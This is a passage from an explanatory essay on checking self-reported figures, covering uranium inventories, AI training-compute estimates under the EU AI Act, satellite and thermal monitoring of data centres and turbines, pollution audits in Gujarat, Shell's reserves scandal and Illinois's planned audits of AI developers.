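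Records written by the declarant are weak evidence if the declarant could have forged them. South Africa let the inspectors take samples of the documents, and agencies in several countries independently dated the ink and paper. Former inspectors recall in the PNNL collection that all the dates agreed. One of them, who reconstructed 15 years of operations with a hand calculator, never doubted the records because he recognised the habits of the individuals who kept them. Forging thousands of such pages, with matching electricity use and breakdowns, would have been far harder than changing a total. Even the honest initial report took seven staff members four years to prepare, according to VCDNP's *Understanding South Africa's Past Nuclear Weapons Programme*.

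The agency's first report had found no evidence that the inventory was incomplete, and later work supported that finding. But the inventory did not show that South Africa had made bombs, which the country's president announced only in March 1993. One former inspector says the agency would otherwise have had to raise the matter itself, because South Africa had much more highly enriched uranium than its research reactor needed.

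Some gaps remained. South Africa withheld shipping documents to protect its foreign suppliers, and had kept no records of the natural and depleted uranium used in the weapons programme. The agency gave lower priority to a similar discrepancy at a second plant, which made only low enriched uranium. According to the Belfer Center at Harvard, the agency was still checking in September 1993 whether the country's account of its low enriched uranium production was complete. Outsiders also cannot repeat the calculation, because the exact amount of highly enriched uranium was still classified in 2019, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. Still, a participant in the inspections judged in a report for SIPRI (2023), a peace research institute in Stockholm, that accounting for the material was complicated but well within the agency's ability. South Africa's cooperation made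 much of the accounting possible.

### Two estimates of training compute

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to keep records that regulators could compare in a similar way. Under Article 51, the law presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, which brings extra duties to assess and reduce risks. Article 52 requires the developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. The developer may argue that its model still poses no systemic risk. Article 53 also applies below the threshold and requires technical documentation that includes the computing resources used, the training time and the energy consumed. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission's powers to enforce them with fines began a year later, and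 models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommend that developers report two estimates. One comes from the model and its data:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, and tokens are the pieces of text it trains on. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters. Some models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these the formula counts only the active parameters.

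The other estimate comes from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × time × peak speed × utilisation.

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical top speed that a training run achieves. It is usually between 20 and 60 per cent, because chips spend time moving data and waiting for earlier calculations to finish.

Meta published enough about its Llama 3.1 405B model to calculate both. The model has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A more detailed calculation by Erben and colleagues, which takes account of the length of the training texts, gives 4.06 × 10^25. For the hardware estimate, Meta's documentation lists 30.84 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, in a cluster of up to 16,384, and a utilisation of 38 to 43 per cent. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second in the number format that Meta mainly used. At 40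 per cent utilisation, this comes to

30.84 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

The two results differ by about 17 per cent, and both are far above the threshold.

The two formulas are less independent than they look, however. Developers usually calculate utilisation from how many tokens the chips process per second and how many operations the model needs per token. The second formula therefore contains the first, so the two will nearly always agree. A regulator can avoid this by ignoring the developer's utilisation figure and trying the whole usual range of utilisation. For Llama, a range of 20 to 60 per cent gives between 2.2 × 10^25 and 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP. This check is weaker, but it depends only on the chips and the hours.

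Erben and colleagues say that honest estimates can differ by up to a factor of two, and they treat a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence that the developer has broken the rules. A developer whose estimates were 0.9 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 FLOP would have one below the legal threshold and one above it. That gap falls between those limits and is too small to prove a violation, so the regulator would have to ask for the inputs and work through them.

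A bigger weakness is that a developer can falsify both estimates consistently. If a company trained a model exactly like Llama but divided both the tokens and the chip-hours by five in its report, the estimates would fall to about 0.76 and 0.89 × 10^25, both below the threshold, and the ratio between them would not change. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparing estimates cannot detect this kind of fraud, and that direct verification would require giving the regulator or a trusted third party access to the hardware.

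The company would find it harder to change figures that someone else holds. At 700 watts per chip, Llama's chip-hours amount to about 21.6 gigawatt-hours of electricity before cooling, while the false report would imply only 4.3. A developer can falsify the energy figure it reports under the Act, but the electricity supplier has its own meter readings. If the developer rents its chips, the cloud company has billing records, though these help less if the two belong to the same group. The Commission might struggle to get these records, since about 75 per cent of data centres are outside Europe. Measuring the model's abilities is another check, because a model that performs unusually well for its reported compute deserves a closer look, although its developer may simply have found a more efficient way to train it.

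Even honestly reported figures depend on what the developer counts. Erben and colleagues would leave out failed experiments and the compute used to generate reusable artificial training data. The second exclusion is debatable, because the Act's preamble lists generating such data among the activities that count. They would also count a model made by combining ten models of 10^25 FLOP each as 10^25 FLOP rather than 10^26, and they acknowledge that a developer could exploit this rule to hide compute.

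### The cost of DeepSeek-V3

The best-known dispute about an AI developer's figures concerns a number that passes these checks. In a December 2024 technical report, the Chinese company DeepSeek put the training cost of its model DeepSeek-V3 at $5.576 million. It calculated this by multiplying 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Nvidia designed the H800, a version of its H100 with slower connections between chips, to meet American export limits.

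The report's other numbers are consistent with each other. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. At a peak of 10^15 operations a second, the chip-hours would give about 10^25 FLOP at full utilisation. The two figures agree if utilisation was about 33 per cent, which is well within the usual range. Much of the training used a number format in which the chips can run twice as fast. Measured against that speed, utilisation was only about 17 per cent, which is a little low but not suspicious. With the 2,048 chips DeepSeek reported, the work would have taken about 57 days.

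DeepSeek had stated that the $5.6 million covered only the official training run and excluded earlier research and experiments, but many readers took it as the cost of developing the model. The figure also left out staff and the purchase of the chips. SemiAnalysis, a research company that follows the chip industry, estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of the same generation and that its servers had cost about $1.6 billion. This doesn't contradict DeepSeek's figure, because a company with 50,000 chips can train one model on 2,048 of them. Neither formula can be used to work out what a company spent before the final run.

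The argument over which chips DeepSeek used is harder to settle. In June 2025 a senior American official told Reuters that the company had obtained large volumes of H100s, which the United States did not allow Nvidia to sell to China. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. The compute formulas cannot show which account is right, because the two chips have nearly the same peak speed.

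DeepSeek disclosed more in September 2025, in a paper in *Nature* about its later model R1. It acknowledged owning A100 chips, an older type, and using them in preparatory work. It put the cost of training R1 on 512 H800s at $294,000. This figure was narrower still, because it excluded the cost of training DeepSeek-V3, the model R1 started from. Neither disclosure gave the company's total stock of chips.

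### Chips sold and chips located

A developer can understate its chip-hours more easily if nobody knows how many chips it has. Regulators could start from production, as the inspectors did with South Africa's uranium. The number of chips sold should equal the number in data centres, storage and transit, plus the number scrapped. Erben and colleagues suggest that chip sellers disclose large transactions and that regulators keep a register of large clusters and their owners. An American executive order of 2023 required companies to report clusters with a theoretical capacity above 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Satellite images can help find the largest sites, and some proposals for AI treaties would have chips confirm their own location.

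The balance for chips is currently much looser than the one for uranium. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The low estimate is smaller than the cluster that trained Llama 3.1 405B, and the median is more than eight times the size of that cluster. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's restricted chips had reached China in three months. At roughly $30,000 each, that would be about 33,000 chips.

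Better sales records alone would not narrow the range much. If a manufacturer sold 3 million chips in a year and auditors could locate them with an error of 5 per cent, the uncertainty would be 150,000 chips, more than the median estimate of smuggling. Auditors would do better to follow individual serial numbers, because each missing chip would then have a last known buyer. But a company can use chips without possessing them. If a Chinese developer rents H100s in a Malaysian data centre, the balance will still show every chip where the seller delivered it.

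## Measurement from outside with satellites, heat cameras and air samples

A government or company has less control over physical traces that outsiders can photograph or sample than over its own records. Such traces include missile bases, city lights, gases in the air and the cooling fans of a data centre. Most are proxies, so an analyst has to calibrate them by working out how the proxy relates to the quantity it stands for in cases where both are known. She then applies that relation where she can see only the proxy. The main risk is that the relation is different in those cases.

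### The missile gap

In November 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of a factory that had made 250 missiles with hydrogen warheads in a year. American intelligence agencies had few sightings to check such claims against, so they estimated how many missiles Soviet industry could build. Early in 1960 they expected the Soviet Union to have 140 to 200 intercontinental missiles on launchers by mid-1961. The supposed Soviet lead, known as the "missile gap", became an issue in the 1960 presidential election.

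American U-2 spy planes had photographed the Soviet test range in Kazakhstan, so analysts knew roughly what a missile base would look like, including its enormous launch pad. They searched along the railways because the missile was too large to travel any other way. They found no finished base, but the planes had covered only part of the country before the Soviet Union shot one down in May 1960 and the flights stopped. The US Air Force could still argue that the missiles were somewhere else.

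The Corona satellites weakened that argument by covering much more ground. The first successful mission, in August 1960, photographed more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined. In June 1961 the official estimate was still 50 to 100 launchers. By September, clearer photographs had helped bring it down to between 10 and 25. Analysts also had documents from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence officer who had begun working for Britain and the United States that spring. He reported that the missile programme was well behind Khrushchev's boasts. Even the new estimate was too high, since the Soviet Union probably had no more than half a dozen launchers.

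### Night lights and economic growth

Satellites also record night-time lights, a proxy for economic activity that a statistical office cannot easily falsify. Martinez (2017) used these lights in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* to test whether authoritarian governments exaggerate their economic growth. The study covers 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, according to a summary by the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago.

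The test depends on an elasticity, which is the percentage by which reported GDP rises when night lights grow by 1 per cent. Leaving out some further terms, the model is

ln(reported GDP) = country effect + year effect + (a + b × autocracy) × ln(night lights).

The country effect absorbs permanent differences between countries, such as one country always emitting little light for its income. The year effect absorbs changes that affect every country at once, such as a new satellite with a more sensitive camera. The elasticity is a in the most democratic countries and rises by b with each step towards autocracy. If all governments were equally honest and light tracked output in the same way everywhere, b would be zero.

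Martinez found that autocracies report more economic growth than democracies for the same growth in night-time lights. If lights grow by 10 per cent in both a democracy and an autocracy, and this normally goes with 3 per cent economic growth, the democracy reports 3 per cent and the autocracy about 4. The main estimate is that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35 per cent, so true growth of 2 per cent is reported as 2.7 per cent. After 20 years at those rates, the economy would have grown by 49 per cent but the government would report 70 per cent. The calculation assumes that democracies report honestly, so if they also exaggerate, the true overstatement is larger.

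The main objection is that light may track output differently in different economies. An autocracy might earn more from oil, subsidise electricity or concentrate its growth in city centres that were already too bright for the satellites to register any change. Any of these could alter the elasticity even if every reported figure were accurate. Martinez controlled for many of these differences, including economic structure and level of development, and the result held, but no set of controls can cover every difference between economies.

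Better evidence is that the exaggeration appears where governments have the opportunity and incentive for it. Martinez split GDP into its components and found the pattern in investment and government spending, for which statisticians rely heavily on the government's own information, but not in private consumption or in exports and imports, which trading partners also record. The pattern also became stronger once countries were too rich to qualify for the World Bank's cheapest loans and no longer had that reason to look poor. Differences in lighting probably would not follow these opportunities and incentives so closely.

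None of this can correct the figures of a particular country, because the 35 per cent is an average over many governments and years.

### An unreported gas

CFC-11 is a gas that manufacturers once used to make insulating foam. It damages the ozone layer, so a treaty, the Montreal Protocol, required all countries to stop producing it by 2010. Governments then reported production close to zero. Inspectors could not visit every foam factory, but the gas spreads through the whole atmosphere, so a few stations can measure its concentration.

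Scientists can work back from the concentration to the emissions because they know roughly how fast sunlight breaks the gas down high in the atmosphere:

emissions = change in the atmospheric stock + amount destroyed.

The atmosphere holds roughly 5.5 million tonnes of CFC-11 and loses about 2 per cent of it a year. With no emissions, the total would fall by about 110,000 tonnes a year. If it falls by only 50,000 tonnes, emissions that year must have been about 60,000 tonnes. Old foam in buildings and refrigerators leaks some CFC-11, but those leaks should shrink as the foam ages.

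In 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka of the US atmospheric agency NOAA reported that the decline in atmospheric CFC-11 had slowed by about half after 2012. The team calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, give or take 5,000 tonnes. Changes in air circulation could explain part of the slowdown, but the difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also widened, which suggested a new source in the north.

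To locate the source, a team led by Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol used stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma. Readings there jump when the wind brings polluted air, and weather models can trace that air back to its origin. In 2019 the team reported that emissions from eastern China had been about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. This rise came mainly from the provinces of Shandong and Hebei and accounted for 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase. The team could not locate the rest because much of the world, including western China, has no station downwind that could detect the emissions.

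Air samples also could not show which factories were responsible. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, approached foam manufacturers in China, and 18 companies in ten provinces admitted to using CFC-11. Emissions then fell sharply in 2018 and 2019, both globally and in eastern China. The speed of the fall is further evidence that someone had been making new CFC-11, because nobody can quickly stop old foam from leaking.

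### Counting cooling units

The chips in a data centre are indoors, but the equipment that gets rid of their heat is usually outside. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the research organisation uses this equipment to estimate computing capacity. Its analysts buy satellite images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less, identify the type of cooling unit, and count the units and their fans. They have calibrated the method on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, which relate a unit's capacity to the number and diameter of its fans and the floor space it takes up. They then calculate

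IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead.

IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment can draw. Dividing by an overhead is necessary because the cooling system also removes heat from lighting and power supplies. To get the whole site's power, Epoch AI multiplies IT power by about 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others, unless it has better information about the site.

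The model can be checked against a permit document for a Google data centre in Omaha, Nebraska. The data centre has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and the model uses these to estimate a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). The permit document gives the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which is about 212 MW using standard conversions.

The estimates are not usually that close. Product specifications suggest that the true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's prediction, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Epoch AI's estimates were between 77 and 118 per cent of the other figures it had for comparison. This range probably makes the method look more accurate than it is, because Epoch AI had tuned the model on the same reference data after finding larger errors. Its further analysis suggests that an estimate of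 IT power will be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 per cent of the time.

Mistaking one type of equipment for another can cause a much larger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got an estimate of 1,500 MW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious external fans, although one can house tens of thousands of chips. Epoch AI therefore compares several kinds of evidence where it can. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, six sources gave estimates of 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. To estimate the number of chips, the analysts often also have to infer which chips a company was buying at the time.

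Coverage is a separate problem from accuracy. In November 2025 the database held 13 American sites with about 15 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). By 3 December 2026 Epoch AI put its coverage at 46 per cent, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent. The interval is wide partly because nobody knows the world total, which Epoch AI estimates from chip sales. Many of the missing sites are probably small ones that nobody has reported. Epoch AI finds most of its sites through news, company announcements and permits, which a government hiding a data centre would try to avoid.

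Satellite images are especially useful for checking claims about construction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with announcements by its builder, Khazna. On 21 April 2025 Khazna said the steel structures were complete. But an image from 3 April shows that parts of the foundations were still missing, and what appears to be the steelwork was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but its schedule also slipped. In October 2024 it promised that the site would be operational by the third quarter of 2025, and by the following April it expected to finish the initial phase only in December 2026.

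### Musk's gigawatt

On 17 January 2026 Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis built by his AI company xAI, was operational. He called it the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world" and promised an upgrade to 1.5 GW in April, according to a footnote in *Notice of Intent to Sue for Violations of the Clean Air Act* (2026), a letter from the NAACP, an American civil rights organisation.

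Two days later Epoch AI replied that the site lacked the cooling to run its reported 550,000 chips at full power, even in winter. It had about 350 MW of cooling capacity and would probably reach 1 GW in May, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* (2026), reposted from Tom's Hardware. If the estimate is off by a factor of 1.4, the true capacity is between 250 and 490 MW. Even twice the estimate would be only 700 MW.

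The electricity supply supports the same conclusion. Colossus 2 still had no grid power in May, according to *Colossus 1 & 2*, a profile by Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects. It ran on gas turbines just across the state border in Southaven, Mississippi. The NAACP counted 27 turbines there in a satellite image from February and put their combined capacity at 495 MW or more. The capacity of each turbine came from xAI's consultant, so this evidence is not fully independent of the company. But an error in the fan estimate would not affect the turbine estimate, and both are well below a gigawatt.

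Epoch AI had also been too optimistic in November 2025, when it forecast that the whole site, including cooling and other overheads, would pass 1 GW in February. That forecast was based partly on the company's plans, while the January estimate relied on equipment already in place.

Better figures followed because the rocket company SpaceX, which Musk also runs, bought xAI in February and then prepared to sell shares to the public. Investors can sue over false statements in SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended version of the document it had to file for the sale. The filing lists about 210 MW of "compute power" for the first cluster at Colossus 2 and 220 MW for the second, and SpaceX expects the next phase to add more than 400 MW. According to the filing, Colossus 2 reached about 1.0 GW at the end of March, ten weeks after Musk's announcement, only when counted together with the older Colossus 1.

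Epoch AI's later estimates seem to come from SpaceX's filing, so their close agreement with it is not evidence that either is correct. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) lists IT power of 239 MW in January, 490 MW in April and 946 MW in June. These figures are almost exactly SpaceX's running totals of 210, 430 and 830 MW multiplied by 1.14, Epoch AI's usual allowance for other computing equipment.

The cooling equipment provides a fairer comparison. In September 2025, shortly before the first cluster of 239 MW came online, Epoch AI counted 121 chillers that could support 200 MW. In June 2026 the cooling was enough for about 850 MW, against the 946 MW implied by SpaceX's figures. The cooling estimates were 16 and 10 per cent below the corresponding figures, well within the method's error range. The power supply in June could support about 900 MW. These checks make SpaceX's account of the site's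 growth believable, though they can't confirm the exact number of chips.

The figures for the individual clusters still add up to about 270 MW less than SpaceX reported, both at the end of March and at the end of June. Epoch AI lists 340 MW of IT power for Colossus 1, or about 300 MW without the allowance for other equipment. Adding the two clusters at Colossus 2 gives about 730 MW at the end of March, when SpaceX reported 1.0 GW. By the end of June the sum was about 1,130 MW, while SpaceX reported 1.4 GW, according to New Project Media's *Musk says SpaceX targeting 20 GW of AI power and cooling infrastructure* (2026).

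Differing definitions may explain some of the gap. SpaceX multiplies the number of installed chips by their "all-in power draw" and says that the result does not represent actual consumption, so chips not yet switched on would count. But the gap did not shrink when the next phase came online, so a lasting difference in method or an underestimate of Colossus 1 seems more likely. By 30 September SpaceX was reporting 1.7 GW, according to Gulf News' *SpaceX revenue surges 161% to $14.6 billion in Q3*.

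### Gas turbines at Memphis and Southaven

The turbines caused a separate dispute because they pollute the air. In January 2025 xAI's affiliate applied for a permit for 15 turbines at Colossus 1 in Memphis. Aerial photographs that spring showed 35. The city's mayor said only 15 were running and the company was storing the others there.

A heat camera can show whether turbines are running, which an ordinary photograph cannot. In April the Southern Environmental Law Center, a group that brings environmental lawsuits, released thermal images showing 33 hot turbines. In July the county gave xAI a permit for 15. An image from October showed 12, which the Federation of American Scientists took as a sign that the company was now keeping within its permit.

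Thermal images can also support a company's account. xAI's consultant told Mississippi's environmental regulator in September 2025 that there would be 18 turbines at Southaven, and aerial photographs on 31 October showed 18, at least nine of them hot. The consultant later reported that the number would rise to 27 in December, and the satellite image from February showed 27. Thermal drone footage by the news organisation Floodlight showed 15 of them running in late January, according to its *A different set of rules*. Such footage shows how many turbines are running at one moment, which is the minimum number the company uses.

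The counts then diverged. By May 2026 campaigners put the number of turbines at 33, while the state regulator told reporters it was 46, according to Canary Media's *Elon Musk's xAI adds more unpermitted gas generators for data centers*. Cleanview counted 59 in satellite images from the middle of that month. Some of the difference reflects timing, since xAI kept adding turbines. The regulator also had no reliable way to track the additions. It said xAI did not have to tell it about new temporary units, and the company had added them without notice, according to Mississippi Today's *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines* (2026).

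Documents later supported the satellite count. In July Reuters obtained emails from xAI's consultants to the regulator that listed 59 turbines, at least 57 of them in Southaven and two at an unidentified site. xAI had publicly acknowledged 27 in January, according to The Next Web's *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*. By October the NAACP cited 69 in its lawsuit against the company, according to Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026).

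xAI does not dispute that it runs turbines without air permits. It argues that they need none, because they are mobile units on trailers that will stay for less than a year. Mississippi's regulator accepted this in July 2025, on condition that each turbine stayed on its trailer and left within 12 months. It has since allowed some to stay five months longer because the permanent turbines, which do have permits, are late. The federal Environmental Protection Agency said in January 2026 that such turbines do need permits, but the Justice Department sided with xAI in June, arguing that the data centre matters to national security.

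On 30 October a federal judge refused xAI's request to dismiss the NAACP's case. She held that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air quality plan, and rejected the company's arguments that the NAACP had no standing and that citizens' lawsuits under the Clean Air Act are unconstitutional, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026). The court has yet to rule on whether xAI must stop the turbines while the case continues. In August the company had said it would replace them with a larger, permitted power plant, which could take at least a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* (2026).

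Counting turbines could not have decided the legal question, which depended on the meaning of "mobile". The images also do not measure pollution. Reuters used manufacturers' specifications and an assumed load of 80 per cent to estimate that 30 of the Southaven turbines could emit nearly 2,500 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. Checking the real emissions would require instruments in the exhaust stacks or, as with CFC-11, in the air downwind.

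### Who uses the chips, and for what

The company using a data centre can change without any visible change to the site. In May 2026 the AI developer Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity at both Colossus sites. SpaceX disclosed the deal in its share filing, quoted in Willison (2026), and added that it was training its own model, Grok 5, at Colossus 2. An analyst with perfect images of every chiller would still have attributed all the capacity to SpaceX. Epoch AI acknowledges that it sometimes does not know who uses a site or how much of it they use, because cloud companies often keep these arrangements secret.

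Analysts also cannot tell from images whether a site is training a new model or answering customers' questions with an old one, since both turn electricity into heat. They can use images to set an upper limit on a developer's training compute, by putting the estimated number of chips into the hardware formula from the EU study. For a large site, this limit is too high to be much use. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 has the computing power of 1.1 million Nvidia H100 chips. At 40 per cent utilisation, that is enough to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in a little over six hours, and the site could look the same throughout.

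## Audits and legal liability for false figures

An auditor who can enter a data centre and read its records can find out who uses the chips and for what. But she also needs a reason to report what she finds, and she may have a reason not to if the company hires and pays her. Legal liability puts pressure on the company instead, because it faces penalties if someone exposes a false figure.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

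Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly audit. For many of them, a certified private firm visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the air and water, and sends its report to the plant and the state regulator. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw the certificate of an auditor who filed false reports. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

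In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. Their experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. They randomly chose 233 plants for the new system and left 240 under the old one. For two years, the researchers assigned an auditor at random to each plant in the new system and paid the auditor from a central fund. The fee in the first year was a flat 45,000 rupees. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually about ten days later. In the second year, pay depended on how close the auditors' readings came to the colleges'. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the least accurate quarter 35,000, and the rest 40,000.

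Near the end of the second year, the colleges repeated measurements at plants in both groups. At plants under the old system, they found 56 per cent of readings within the legal limits, but the auditors' figure had been 29 percentage points higher. If every error favoured the plants, about a third of the readings the auditors reported as compliant were false. Under the new system, the auditors' figure was only about 5 percentage points higher than the colleges'.

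Under the old system, 73 per cent of the auditors' readings for particles in boiler smoke were between three quarters of the legal limit and the limit. The colleges found only 19 per cent in that range, and 59 per cent above the limit. This clustering suggests that auditors invented some readings, presumably choosing ones that would pass without looking suspiciously good. Some plants were much cleaner than their audits indicated, perhaps because inventing a narrow pass was cheaper than measuring a very low reading. The clustering shrank but did not disappear under the new system, when 39 per cent of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, against 14 per cent of the colleges'.

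Some firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported 18 percentage points fewer compliant readings at the plants where the researchers had assigned them than at their other plants. More honest auditors choosing to join the new system therefore cannot explain the change.

The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found average pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings spread around their average). The fall was mainly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the limits barely changed. This fits how the regulator punished violations. It threatened to close plants or cut off their electricity in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where it was less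 than 1.5 times the limit. The size of the fall is uncertain, because a few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for much of it. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1 per cent of readings, the estimated effect was about half as large.

The experiment cannot show how much each change contributed, because every plant under the new system got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the pay mattered, but the researchers had no randomly chosen group that got the other changes without it. The changes probably also depend on one another. Auditors can take a higher fee and still invent readings if nobody checks them, and a reputation for leniency still brings in work if plants can choose their auditors. A government that copied only one change could therefore not expect the same result. The experiment also ended after two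 years, before the colleges had much time to start colluding with the auditors.

### Shell's oil reserves

Between January and May 2004, Shell removed 4.47 billion barrels of oil and gas from its "proved" reserves, or 23 per cent of the total it had declared for the end of 2002. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the sale of shares, allows companies to count as proved only what they can recover with "reasonable certainty" under existing prices and conditions. Because this definition is cautious, companies should later revise their figures upward far more often than downward.

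Shell's staff followed company guidelines that were looser than the SEC's standard of reasonable certainty, according to the SEC's *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2004). In 1998, after lagging its competitors for several years in replacing the oil it pumped, Shell told its operating units to raise the proved reserves of mature fields to the most likely amount. A field that will most likely yield 100 million barrels may have an even chance of yielding less, so that amount is far from reasonably certain. The new method added more than 1.2 billion barrels by 2001, but Shell told the public only that its estimation methods "have been refined".

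The guidelines also let staff count gas that had no buyer. In 1997 Shell added the equivalent of more than 550 million barrels of oil to its proved reserves from Gorgon, a gas field off Australia, although it had no sales contract and had not made a final decision to develop the field. None of its partners in Gorgon counted any proved reserves there. By December 2002 Shell's staff considered the entry "dodgy", but it stayed in the accounts until 2004.

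Shell had an internal reserves auditor, a retired engineer who worked part-time, without staff, and covered the whole world. He visited each operating unit at most once every four years, could not order anyone to change a figure, and reported to the managers whose figures he audited. From January 1999 until September 2003 he rated no unit "unsatisfactory". Yet in three successive annual reports he warned that the Nigerian reserves depended on unrealistic production forecasts, and in January 2002 he wrote that Shell's practice was sometimes too lenient for the SEC. Shell's problem was therefore partly that the auditor lacked independence and partly that nobody had to act on his findings.

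Senior executives knew of the problem too. According to a note they received in February 2002, about 1 billion barrels belonged to projects that might never go ahead, and Shell might be unable to produce another 1.3 billion before its licences expired. The note did not recommend removing any of these barrels from the reported reserves. That September, the head of exploration and production wrote to his colleagues about the conditions under which the market could be "fooled". A month later he told the group's chairman that if he interpreted the disclosure rules literally, "we would have a real problem". In the meantime, Shell had added 380 million barrels from a field in Kazakhstan that it had not yet decided to develop.

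Shell paid $120 million to settle with the SEC, without admitting or denying the agency's findings, and £17 million to settle with Britain's financial regulator, according to the SEC's *Royal Dutch Petroleum Company and the "Shell" Transport and Trading Company, P.L.C* (2004). It also promised to spend $5 million on a compliance programme. The chairman and the head of exploration and production resigned at the boards' request. The American penalty was less than 3 cents per overstated barrel, or about 2 per cent of the $6.6 billion by which Shell had overstated its future cash flows.

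Liability did not prevent the overstatement, which went back to at least 1997. But the law gave Shell's staff a definition that the company could not rewrite. When the SEC published guidance on it in 2000 and 2001, the auditor and the executives could see that Shell's guidelines fell short, and their warnings in 2002 referred to the SEC's rules. Shell also announced the first correction before any government agency got involved. Fear of liability may have contributed to this, although the SEC's order mainly describes a series of unfavorable internal reviews that became hard to ignore. The investigation that followed made the executives' notes public. No comparable regulator could demand the internal records behind Kuwait's official reserve figures.

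### Who would audit AI developers

Most laws on advanced AI rely on documents that developers write themselves. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, describes an Illinois law signed in July 2026 as a shift from self-reported compliance to independent verification. The Illinois law follows those of California and New York in many respects, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, but those two laws do not require outside audits.

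The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires yearly audits, from 1 January 2028, of developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. An auditor must assess whether the developer has substantially complied with its duties to publish and follow a safety framework and to report on new models. The developer must provide all the materials the auditor reasonably needs, but it can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

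The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment cannot depend on the result, but an auditor may still hope that the developer will hire her again next year. The Act does not limit how many years she can audit the same developer, though even Gujarat's old system had such a limit. It also has no provision for repeating a sample of her work, and its penalties apply to developers, not auditors.

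A well-known AI auditor with a reputation to protect may behave better than a small company selling cheap pollution audits in Gujarat, so the Gujarat results don't show that AI auditors will invent their findings. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation can matter more when a market has only a few auditors, but point out that this did not keep reporting reliable in the United States.

Illinois could copy more of the experiment. The Act already makes large developers pay a share of the state's costs of running the law, and a similar fund could pay auditors whom the state assigns. A second team could repeat a random sample of each auditor's checks. This would work well for a test score or a computing log, but less well for a judgement that a company's safety procedures are adequate, because two honest auditors may disagree. However good the auditors are, a developer may avoid audits entirely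 by hiding enough of its training compute to appear below 10^26 operations.

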